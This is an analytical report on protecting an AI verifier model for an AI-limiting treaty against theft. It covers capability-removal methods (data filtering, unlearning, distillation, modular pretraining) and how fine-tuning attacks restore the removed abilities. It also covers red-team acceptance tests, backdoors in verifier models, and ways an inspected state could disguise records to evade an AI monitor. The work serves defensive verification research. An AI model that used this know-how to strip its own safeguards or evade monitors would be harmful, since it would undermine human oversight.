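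CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has also produced longer estimates. It rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier. It placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In cyber work, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rates GLM-5.3 a little lower than Anthropic's account suggests.

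B should use the lag for the ability it most fears losing. When in doubt, it should use the longer figure, because a longer lag means a larger gain for the thief. If B's verifier is an unreleased model, all of these figures understate the lag.

Suppose that B installs a verifier six months ahead of public models, and that somebody steals it four months later. If public progress continues at the same pace, the thief has a two-month lead, after which anyone can download something as good. The effects could outlast the lead, because in two months a thief could break into networks and stay there, or train a better model of its own. A criminal group with few chips would have an advantage for longer, because the public equivalent may at first be too large for it to run. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

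### Why a freeze makes the same theft more serious

The calculation above assumes that public models keep improving, but a treaty that limits AI may be meant to stop that improvement. If the treaty freezes progress on the day of the theft and holds for five years, the thief's two-month lead lasts five years and two months.

A slowdown has a similar effect. If a verifier is L months ahead when B installs it, somebody steals it t months later, and public progress runs at a fraction s of its old speed throughout, the thief's lead lasts

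L/s − t

months. With L = 6 and t = 4, full speed gives the two months of the first example. Half speed gives eight months, so halving the pace makes the lead four times as long. At a tenth of the old speed it lasts 56 months, and in a complete freeze it has no end.

The verifier exists only if there is a treaty, but the four-month lag comes from a world without one. The stricter the treaty, the less B can rely on that figure to conclude that a stolen frontier model would soon be outdated. An exception would be a treaty that also deliberately spreads capable AI, as a proposal known as Plan A would.

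A thief's gain also depends on what the treaty freezes. If the treaty sets a ceiling on ability and lets everyone rise to it, public models will eventually catch up with a verifier at or below the ceiling, and the thief's lead will disappear. A verifier above the ceiling would be much more valuable to steal, because nobody could lawfully make another.

The same treaty would make the weights harder for A to use. B also checks A's known data centres for unapproved models, so A would need hidden chips to run the stolen one at scale. A third state that never signed would not face these checks. It might be the more dangerous thief during a freeze, even though A has much easier access to the room.

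### A rival that is already close

There is a good argument that the main suspect has little to gain. The treaty would probably be between the leading AI powers, and each would already have models close to the other's best. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten two leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Until then, American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

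The headline went too far, because Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's broader measure when it came out. But even three months of progress would be a small gain for a state that would be risking a treaty, and a state whose own models were as capable as B's would gain almost nothing from running B's.

Moonshot also planned to let anyone download Kimi K3. When a state close to the frontier publishes its best models, every other state can start from nearly the same level. The third state would then have good models but be short of chips and skilled staff, which it couldn't get by stealing weights.

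However, the argument covers only the ability in the weights. A rival at the frontier also has the most to hide from the verifier and the best staff to study a copy. Even if A had no use for B's model as a worker, it could still want the model badly, because knowing what the verifier misses could be worth as much as whatever the treaty forbids. So B can't conclude that its weights are safe from A just because A has good models of its own.

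### What cooperation gives away without a theft

A could also gain ability from the project without stealing anything. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that joint safety work can advance the most capable AI everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a backdoor. They judge that research on verification and on shared protocols carries less risk than shared infrastructure or joint methods for evaluating models.

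The paper argues that verification research can be trusted because it mostly confirms claims whose truth the owner already knows. Proving how much computing went into a training run, for example, doesn't teach anyone how to train a better model. This is convincing for hash checks and recomputation, but a verifier model that can judge conversations and code is closer to an evaluation method, which the paper rates as riskier. It warns that a way of measuring a dangerous ability could become "a guiding measure" for someone trying to build it, which would create the grader problem even if nothing were stolen.

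They also worry about elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which noticeably improved language models' answers on many tasks and has since been added to commercial products. If A and B built a verifier together, the weaker side's engineers would see how the stronger side trains, instructs and tests its models, and would take that knowledge home even if the room kept the weights secure.

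Some technology is simple enough to share safely. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which it could explain without revealing weapons secrets. A program that recomputes an AI model's outputs is probably safe to share too, but a frontier model and the methods for making one are not.

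Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing verification tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. This suits a hash-checking program better than a verifier model, because B can repair the program's flaws as people report them, while A could study an openly developed model for as long as it wanted.

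## Making the model narrow or weak, and testing whether it stays so

B would have much less to lose if its verifier could only verify. B can limit access to the model, for example by allowing it to give only short verdicts, answer only a fixed list of questions, or run only a few times per inspection. Software and guards around the model enforce these limits, so the limits would not apply to a stolen copy of the weights. B can also limit the weights themselves, so that the model lacks other abilities wherever it runs.

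Anthropic has tried limiting models both with safeguards around them and through training. In June, Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 would hand questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model. Mythos 5, which fewer customers could use, was the same model without some of the safeguards, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would in effect have stolen Mythos 5. With the earlier Opus 4.7, according to ITPro, Anthropic tried during training to reduce the model's cyber abilities specifically. Any resulting limit would be in the weights, so a thief would copy it too and then try to remove it by fine-tuning.

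A limit in the weights can make a model narrow or make it weak (worse at everything). B can easily guarantee weakness by training the verifier with less compute, because a thief who wants a frontier model would still have to do the training that B left out. But a weak model is usually also a poor judge. A narrow model could judge well and still be nearly useless to a thief, provided it stays narrow when someone retrains it.

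Many specialised models would not stay narrow. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that its developers retrained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that this retraining cut the model's accuracy on a standard test of general software tool use from 89.4% to nearly zero. Training on 100 examples, all of them about Lean, then substantially improved its general tool use, so the earlier retraining had hidden the ability without removing it. If B made its verifier by fine-tuning a frontier model, a thief could probably restore its general tool use just as easily.

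### Small models and pruned models

The safest narrow model is a small one that B trains from scratch on its one task. This works well for sorting records by type, and a thief would gain nothing from the weights of such a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used a pair of models with 122 million weights between them to pick out the medical words in web pages. The pair scored 0.88 out of 1, while a general-purpose model about three times the size scored 0.81.

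Training a network only on examples of a hard task may not teach it that task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed this with an artificial puzzle in *On the creation of narrow AI*. The network receives a string of ones and zeros and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. An easy puzzle uses four positions, and the hard one combines four easy puzzles, for a total of sixteen positions. None of the 40 networks they trained on the hard puzzle alone learned it within two billion examples. When they mixed in the easy puzzles, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, most within 200 million examples.

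Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle contrived, and point out that self-driving cars work without broad training on text. But judging an influence campaign seems to depend on simpler skills, such as following a conversation and noticing when someone is joking. If a model can learn to judge campaigns only after learning those skills, B has to start with a general model and narrow it.

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network. The developer estimates how much worse the model would do at the wanted task without each neuron, removes the neurons that matter least, and briefly trains the model on the task to recover lost performance. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, with predicting Python code as the wanted task. For a given final size, pruning needed much less data than training a new model or distilling a larger one.

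However, removing neurons at random worked about as well after the repair, which suggests the model has no separate set of Python neurons to keep. In the puzzle networks, some of an unwanted skill could often be recovered even after pruning as far as the wanted skill allowed. Adding a training penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero solved this problem for the puzzle networks. What else the pruned Llama could still do was not tested. So B can use pruning to get a smaller verifier, but has little reason to expect it to be narrow.

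Newer work has had mixed results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some abilities depend on a small number of attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. But it disabled those heads to locate the abilities, which is easier than stopping a thief from rebuilding them. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes attempts to remove 24 abilities, one at a time, from another small Llama model. Most could be removed with moderate side effects. Trying to remove language generation lowered its score by only 22 points, while the model's perplexity (roughly, how many words it is choosing between) rose from 11 to 51. The paper attributes this to text generation's use of broad, shared circuitry. This is a problem for B, which calls for something close to an inspector that can read but can't write.

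### Leaving subjects out of training

B could also stop the model from learning dangerous subjects. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they read an enormous amount of text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The filtering did not weaken the models' other abilities.

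They then attacked the models as a thief would, by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) from papers on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this substantially, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards. But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt included a passage containing it. B could therefore keep reference books in the auditing environment and out of the weights, though this would help only with knowledge that the thief couldn't also look up.

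O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents. General reasoning comes from nearly all documents, so B can't filter it out and still have a model that reads well. B could use filtering to get a capable general model that knows no virology, which would be useful, but the model wouldn't be narrow.

Even a subject filtered out of the training data may be easy to restore. Rathi and Radford filtered out individual medical words, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had dropped whole documents. Before any attempt to restore the ability, Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, point out that fine-tuning restored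 the medical ability with less than 0.2% as much text as pretraining had used, and that this share falls as models grow.

Their own experiments suggest why. They trained chess models without any training signal for positions in which the king is in check, and later restored it. The best of these models then learned to respond to check with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting a warm-up period. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one, so the models had picked up most of the skill from the rest of the game rather than simply becoming faster learners. A language model with 7 billion weights regained a programming language in the same way. The further a model had progressed in general, the less data it needed, which is awkward for B because it most wants to limit the capable verifiers.

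B could weaken the model further in a subject by training against it as well as leaving it out of the data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of pretraining and, after every 50 ordinary steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. To match an unfiltered model, their billion-weight model needed about 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained only with filtering. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, roughly the length of fifteen novels, and Glarou and Jaggi say that these budgets are small in absolute terms.

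### Unlearning, and copying what is left into a new model

Unlearning is further training that suppresses an ability the model already has. It takes far less computation than repeating pretraining, but fine-tuning quickly undoes it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) covers a number of well-known methods. Some slowed relearning when the learning rate (how much training adjusts the weights at each step) was low, but none prevented it once enough rates had been tried.

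Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's answers can't reveal whether a capability that seems to have been removed survives in its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model trained from scratch on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's Korean had survived in its original weights, which the new model never had.

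This suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn the ability and then distil the result into a fresh model. In some of the tests by Lee and colleagues, the distilled model resisted relearning nearly as well as one that had never seen the unwanted data. They also tried a cheaper version that partly scrambles the old weights before distilling:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

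The model is unchanged when α is 0 and starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. At its strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing. It did less well in a more realistic test on a model with two billion weights, where it lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge by almost 5% and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues think they didn't distill that model for long enough.

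B could go further and train the new model only on a stronger verifier's judgements. Skills that those judgements never display would be unlikely to transfer. This is probably B's best route to a narrow model, although none of these experiments tried it, and it may run into the trouble Michaud and colleagues had with the hard puzzle. It's also expensive. Pruning costs less because it reuses the old weights, but those weights contain the unwanted abilities.

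### Knowledge that can be cut out

Another approach is to choose in advance where the model will store a subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), as part of an Anthropic research programme. They reserved a small part of a network for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights could change. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. At the end of training, they set those weights to zero.

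The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has started to specialise, unlabelled biology text still mostly changes the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning. The method slowed training by about 6%.

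In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models of up to 5 billion weights, removing a module had much the same effect as filtering the training data. Their attack to recover the removed knowledge used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a thief with more data or computing power would recover part of it. The modules work together, so a thief who takes all of them has the whole model. B would have to delete the modules before the weights enter A's building, because switching them off there would be just another limit on access.

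| Limit | Model and missing subject | Fine-tuning text needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion weights, medicine | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning (the same) | 1 billion, medicine | 0.15 million |
| Filtering single words (the same) | 1 billion, medicine | 0.23 million |
| Filtering plus training against the subject (the same) | 1 billion, medicine | 2.09 million |
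| Unlearning (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million, biology | 13 million |
| Strict filtering, or reserved weights (the same) | 254 million, biology | 92 million |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion, weapons-related biology | Still resisting after 305 million |

The figures for filtering differ by a factor of more than 3,000, partly because the teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered model could. O'Brien and colleagues used difficult factual questions, and a model can learn the style of a subject long before it learns the facts. B needs to know what each team counted as recovery before it can treat any of these figures as a measure of a method's strength.

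Every row also describes a model that lost one subject and kept everything else. B wants a model that keeps one skill and loses the rest, and filtering out subjects will not produce that, however many are removed.

### Judging draws on the same knowledge as doing

To tell a defensive security test from preparation for an attack, a model has to know what attacks look like, and that is much of what an attacker needs to know. If recognizing attacks and producing them depend on the same knowledge, B can't remove the model's ability to produce them without also removing its ability to recognize them.

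DeepSeek's model, which both wrote and graded proofs, suggests that the ability to judge work is close to the ability to produce it. Marosi and Antal's chess models show how close the two can be. A model with no training signal for positions in check put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, so it played those positions very badly. But it could already judge the legal replies: the one it ranked highest was the human player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The first million tokens of the missing training, 0.9% of what a new model needed, moved a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check and left its ranking of the legal ones unchanged. A verifier that judges code well but writes it badly might need equally little practice to get better at writing it.

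Rathi and Radford, however, fitted a simple classifier to the inner workings of their filtered models and found that the models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones. The filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. So a model can recognise a subject it knows almost nothing about. That is enough to enforce a ban on the whole subject, but not a rule that allows vaccine research and forbids weapons research.

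Some things are also far easier to check than to produce. Anyone can confirm that 43 times 47 is 2,021, but finding those two factors from 2,021 takes longer, and the difference grows enormously with longer numbers. A simple fixed program can check a Lean proof that only a frontier model could have found. In both cases, the producer hands over something that makes checking easy. Nobody knows what A could hand over to prove that a few thousand messages were innocent, although declarations and explanations help. A model that recognises a warhead from radiation readings avoids this difficulty because it never has to understand language.

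The overlap therefore seems smallest for checks that B could do with simple tools anyway. When a check requires judgement, B should expect the verifier to know a good deal about how to do the forbidden thing, and should measure how much of that knowledge a thief could use.

### An acceptance test

B can find out by attacking its own model. It gives the weights to a red team, people whose job is to behave like the thief, and sets a target, such as the cyber ability of B's best unreleased model. The team may use the verifier in any way, including as a grader for some other model, and may also use everything public. A second team with equal skill, data and equipment has only the public models. Call the first team's cost of reaching the target V and the second team's M. The verifier passes if

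V ≥ 0.9 × M

or whatever other fraction B chooses. The difference, M − V, is what the thief saves by stealing the weights, so the test also puts a price on part of G. B should record the time each team takes as well, since a state may care more about months than about money.

As an example with invented costs, suppose the second team would need $40 million to bring the best public model up to the target, so a verifier passes if V is at least $36 million. B has three candidate verifiers and has measured each one's recognition rate, r, for the type of violation that candidate misses most often. The last column gives 3 / (r × p) with violations in 1% of records.

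| Candidate | V | Share of M | r | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, fine-tuned to inspect | $0.1 million | 0.25% | 0.6 | 500 |
| Frontier model, pretrained without cyber material | $6 million | 15% | 0.5 | 600 |
| Small new model, distilled from a strong verifier's judgements | $38 million | 95% | 0.2 | 1,500 |

Only the small new model passes. It needs three times as many checks as the first candidate, but stealing it would save a thief $2 million, compared with $39.9 million for the first. If its r had been close to zero for some type of violation, B would have had no verifier that could both do its job and pass this test.

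If B gives the red team $1 million and the team doesn't reach the target, B has learned only that V is more than $1 million, or 2.5% of M. Confirming a pass directly would cost nearly $36 million. A cheaper method is to give both teams the same small budgets and compare how far they get. Hidden abilities tend to come back early in fine-tuning, as they did after unlearning in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, so a small budget should be enough to catch a verifier that only looks narrow. This method is less useful for distinguishing a $6 million barrier from a $38 million one.

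Computing is often the smallest part of the cost. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips, which at an assumed $4 per chip-hour is $136. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues took their fine-tuning text from a set of biology and other weapons-related data and tests, which they say cost more than $200,000 to make. A state with its own laboratories already has plenty of data, so B should not rely on data being scarce and should give the red team good data.

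The red team should also try many kinds of attack. It could follow *TamperBench* (2026), which ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and tuned the settings separately for each pair of attack and model. The team should be allowed to put documents in the prompt, because none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this when it was combined with fine-tuning.

B shouldn't replace any of this with an ordinary exam. In Marosi and Antal's experiments, many of the models scored near the bottom on the withheld skill. Those scores correctly predicted which of two models would relearn it more easily in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. A measure based on how well a fully trained model at the same general level would do was right for 85% of pairs. Glarou and Jaggi similarly found that one version of their method raised the error on medical text about 23 times as much as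 another but took no more fine-tuning to undo.

Such tests are still rare. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model known to have had published results from hostile fine-tuning before its release. Unlike a company that releases its model's weights, B would itself bear the loss if the verifier's missing capabilities were easy to restore. B therefore has a strong reason to test honestly, and it needn't show A the results.

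### Cheating that a narrow model has never seen

The main objection to a narrow verifier is that A will invent a new way to cheat. A general model might flag a record that makes no sense, while a narrow one is trained only on the kinds of cheating that B thought of. A chess experiment by Marosi and Antal shows how badly training can carry over to new cases. They took a small model whose training had included no checks and trained it on replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block. Its probability of a legal move in such positions rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 0.39 to 0.35. Training on blocks fixed this, but someone had to know that the model needed them.

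B could reply that several narrow models can split the job. One might look for genetic data, another for code that attacks networks, and a third for accounts that post in step with one another. Each would be worth little to a thief, and B could add a new one whenever it learned of a new trick. Separately trained models would also have different blind spots.

But using more models produces more false alarms. If ten models each wrongly flag 1% of innocent records, independently of one another, together they flag nearly 10%. In a sample of 1,500 innocent records, that is about 143 false accusations, compared with 15 from a single model. A thief who steals all ten models also gets all ten skills, and Roland and colleagues' modules show that separately trained parts can work well together when they are designed to.

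A could also spread a violation across the boundaries. The messages might look like marketing, the accounts like customers and the payments like ordinary advertising, so only a person or system that saw them all together would suspect a campaign. Combining the findings requires the general understanding that B was trying to keep out of the room. People could combine them if there were few enough, but they would learn more of A's secrets.

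B could have the models flag anything unfamiliar, to catch cheating that fits none of them. Rathi and Radford think that their filtered models recognised medical text partly because it was unlike their training data, and a verifier might pick out strange records in the same way. This would catch an unusual project that A had not tried to hide. It would be much less effective against records that A's best AI had disguised to look familiar.

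## What earlier treaties did to limit inspection instruments

Inspectors have used instruments that miss things before. Earlier arms-control agreements limited the cameras, chemical analysers and radiation detectors that inspectors could use, mostly to protect the inspected side's secrets. A would want a limited verifier for the same reason, but B also wants to lose as little as possible if somebody steals the verifier. The earlier limits are useful to B mainly because the parties to those agreements had to find ways to confirm them.

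### Cameras that every member could buy

The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military activity. The United States and Russia already had satellites that could do this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* explains that the flights let countries without satellites take part in this monitoring.

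Article IV of the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limits film and video cameras to a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners to 50 centimetres and radar to 3 metres. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects appear separate, so members accepted that even the best permitted camera would blur together two objects 20 centimetres apart.

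The treaty sets a minimum height for using each sensor, because a camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres resolves 10 centimetres from 1,000 metres. The observed state can forbid a sensor if the aircraft has to fly below that height. Any member may help certify another's sensors. The observed state lays out a calibration target near the airfield, and either side can ask for the aircraft to fly over it. Covers block the sensors on the way in and out, and the crew can remove the covers only from outside the aircraft. If a flight produces two original films, the state that didn't supply the aircraft chooses which one to keep, so tampering with either would be risky.

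Sensors must also be "commercially available to all States Parties". This rule comes closest to solving B's problem, because a state that kept another state's camera would gain only something it could have bought.

Every member must consent before new types of sensor are added or the permitted ones are improved. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia asked in 2016 to use digital sensors, and some people objected that these would let it gather more precise intelligence. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. AI models improve much faster than cameras, so if A could veto every upgrade, B might soon be using a badly outdated verifier.

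### Analysers that report only what is on a list

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary chemical plants to check that they aren't making weapons. Their main instrument separates a sample into its component chemicals and identifies each by its mass, so it can reveal a company's secret recipe as easily as a nerve agent. *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* (Mcguire and Martin, 1997) quotes an early requirement that the equipment record relevant chemicals but suppress "other information unrelated to the purpose of the inspection".

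The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, explains that a program called AMDIS compares each component of a sample with a reference library, treats a match above 80% as an identification, and displays only the chemical that the inspectors are looking for. American officials check the results against the library. The company can also ask to use its own instrument, with AMDIS installed, while the inspectors watch.

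Other checks cover the equipment itself. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for British firms, says that the inspectors' equipment arrives in sealed bags and that a British technical adviser compares it with a list of approved items. Before the inspectors leave, officials make sure no data remain on their hard drives.

The OPCW acknowledges that this restricted mode may prevent its chemists from identifying everything in a sample. The OPCW's library covers about 5,000 chemicals and may not include a banned chemical that a plant is making. A narrow AI verifier could likewise miss a new kind of cheating. When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, however, its analysts can look for any chemical, listed or not.

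B could copy this by using a narrow model for routine inspections and bringing in a stronger one only when there is evidence of a violation. The stronger model would then spend much less time in A's building. But it would arrive when A might be preparing to leave the agreement, which is when A is most likely to seize the room.

AMDIS also limits only what the inspectors see. The instrument still records the whole sample, so a thief could run it without AMDIS. That isn't a concern, because many laboratories own such instruments. But if B put a frontier model behind a similar filter, a thief would get the model.

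### Warhead detectors that answer yes or no

Nuclear treaties have mostly counted missiles and bombers and inferred the number of warheads from them (Yan and Glaser, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification for Arms Control and Disarmament*). A treaty that limited warheads directly would require inspectors to determine whether a sealed container holds one. They could do this by measuring the radiation it emits, but the measurement would also reveal how the warhead is built. Under New START, the last American-Russian treaty on long-range weapons, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object contained no nuclear material.

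An information barrier sits between the detector and the inspector, processes the secret measurement, and displays only a result such as "pass" or "fail". The United Kingdom and Norway began developing one together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping it build any and bars Norway from accepting such help. Norwegian inspectors therefore could not be allowed to learn anything useful for making a weapon.

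NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, describes the device, which identifies radioactive sources inside sealed containers, as robust, simple and relatively cheap. A container could hold the right material without holding a warhead, so inspectors would also use other techniques to track each item during dismantlement. The two countries also worked on managed access, or rules about where visitors may go and what they may see. They practised in 2008 and 2009 on a single "notional warhead", according to the UK government, so these exercises did not show how the method would work on a real weapon.

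China's nuclear weapons laboratory also built an experimental barrier. *模拟核弹头核查中能谱遮盖技术的概念研究* (a 2001 concept study of masking radiation spectra, by Liu, Hu and colleagues) describes one setting that let the host hide parts of the measurement it considered sensitive, as long as it showed the inspectors the parts they had asked for. Another setting displayed only "uranium warhead", "plutonium warhead" or "not a nuclear warhead". Liu and colleagues preferred the second setting because it protected secrets better and because they worried that inspectors would have less confidence in a measurement that the host had partly covered.

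Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, tried to avoid recording the secret at all. Suppose a detector shows at most 1,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead would add 400 at a certain position. The host secretly preloads that detector with 600 bubbles and sets the detectors at every other position in the same way. A genuine warhead then brings all the detectors to 1,000, which reveals nothing about its shape, while a fake leaves some of them too low or too high. However, the host needs a real warhead to work out the preloads, and the inspectors need some reason to believe that it is real.

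### China's neural network for warheads

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a neural network to judge whether an object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The design, from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, needs no reference warhead and is the closest thing yet to a narrow AI verifier for nuclear rivals.

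A source bombards the object with neutrons that split uranium-235, the kind that weapons need, but have too little energy to split much of the more common uranium-238. The splitting atoms release faster neutrons, and 1,024 bubble detectors count them. Without a safeguard, the counts would show that the object was round, and an inspector who knew enough about the source could use them to work out the design.

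A polyethylene plate 10 centimetres thick prevents this by scattering the neutrons and scrambling the image. It has 400 holes, and the inspected side plugs 60% of them in a secret pattern. Because the share of plugged holes never changes, the overall strength of the signal stays comparable from one pattern to the next.

Lyu and colleagues generated the training data by computer simulation. One simulated warhead follows a simplified published design with 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. In some of the fakes, the uranium is only 49% uranium-235 instead of about 96%. Another fake is missing 4 of the 12 kilograms. The network learns to output 1 for a genuine object and 0 for a fake. Lyu and colleagues also used other warhead designs that they say they can't publish.

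The network accepts loose pieces of uranium as genuine if they have the same mass and enrichment as the uranium in a warhead. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that the network protects design secrets, because it responds to the material and not to how the parts fit together. But a state could present loose uranium as a dismantled warhead and keep the real one, though it would have to give up as much uranium as the warhead contains.

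The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, describes the network's accuracy as extremely high. The research paper gives no accuracy figure, and everything in it is simulated. It also doesn't compare the network with adding up the counts, although it notes that the fakes release clearly fewer neutrons. All the fakes it describes contain less uranium-235 than the real core. About 24 kilograms of the 49% uranium would contain as much uranium-235 as the real core, and might fool both the network and a simple total.

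Lyu and colleagues would repeat the test to make cheating harder. They compare it to a puzzle in which someone claims to know the password to a door inside a ring-shaped cave. A bluffer has a one-in-two chance of coming out on the side the inspector names, so the chance of doing it 16 times in a row is 1 in 65,536. Repetition works in the puzzle because each round is independent. But a decoy that fools the network through one plate will probably fool it through the next, just as a weak verifier keeps missing the same disguise however many records B checks.

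Both sides would run the simulations, train the network and seal it together, using data that the inspected side declares about its nuclear material. Neither would have to accept a model that the other had trained alone. But if the simulations include real warhead designs, the inspectors could learn those designs during training, before the network is sealed. Using only invented designs would avoid this, though the inspectors would then need other evidence that the network works on real ones. According to The Star, the project has overcome only one of its three obstacles, training on sensitive data. The project still has to convince China's military that nothing will leak, and persuade other countries, especially the United States, to give up older methods. Training the network inside a Chinese institute is also much easier than training it jointly with a rival.

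The finished network might also give away secrets. A thief with a copy could test simulated objects on it to find the least uranium an object could contain and still pass. That would help a cheat, and if the training data came from real weapons, it might also reveal something about them. The network can't write software or read a sentence, so it is about as narrow as B could want, but both sides would still have to guard its weights.

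### Electronics that neither side trusts

Lyu and colleagues criticise information barriers because complex electronics can hide back doors. Their own bubble detectors contain no electronics, but the neural network has to run on a computer. Scrambling limits what the inspectors could learn through a back door in that computer, but it doesn't stop the inspected side from hiding a back door that makes the network pass a decoy.

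Nobody has solved this problem even for much simpler devices. *Hardware Security at the Limit*, a talk on nuclear verification, notes that almost thirty years of research produced several prototypes but no viable, widely accepted system. The host needs to be sure that the device can't leak secrets, and the inspector that it reports accurately. Whoever last had the device alone could have altered it. Buying it from a shop doesn't help if the host then stores it until the inspection. If the inspector takes it home afterwards for testing, it may contain the host's secrets. Even a close look inside may not reveal tampering, because researchers have sabotaged chips by changing the impurities in the silicon, without adding parts or altering the layout.

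New START's neutron counters avoided much of this trouble because they did so little. Inspectors mainly checked that the counters responded to a known radioactive source. B could similarly test a verifier on known violations, but a model with a back door might pass every test and still approve any record containing a certain phrase.

With a simple device, the inspector could also bring two identical copies and let the host choose one to use and one to take apart. If B did this with a verifier model, A would get the weights from the copy it took apart. Joint training would avoid handing over a secret model, but each side would then have had access to the weights and a chance to plant a back door.

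### What B can copy

| Treaty practice | Equivalent for a verifier model | What it does to a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a camera's resolution over a target | Attack the model to see which abilities return | Limits it, as far as the tests can show |
| Set a minimum flying height | Limit the computing power and tools in the room | Nothing |
| Display only listed chemicals | Release only short verdicts | Nothing |
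| Scramble radiation before it reaches the detectors | Remove unnecessary secrets from records before the model reads them | Nothing |
| Use only sensors that all members can buy | Use an open-weight model | Leaves the thief with no new general ability |

Several of these practices would help A keep its secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, proposes a standard called "filterability", under which the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He warns that better analysis can make inspection harder to accept, because a state must also consider what a rival could infer from stored data with later technology. A might therefore want a weaker verifier too, and might object to B re-examining old records with newer models, which is one of B's best ways to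 make up for a weak model.

The camera's limit is much easier to verify than a model's. The camera's resolution at a given height is a single number that can be measured directly by flying over a target. B has only its red team's estimate of how hard a model's hidden abilities are to bring out.

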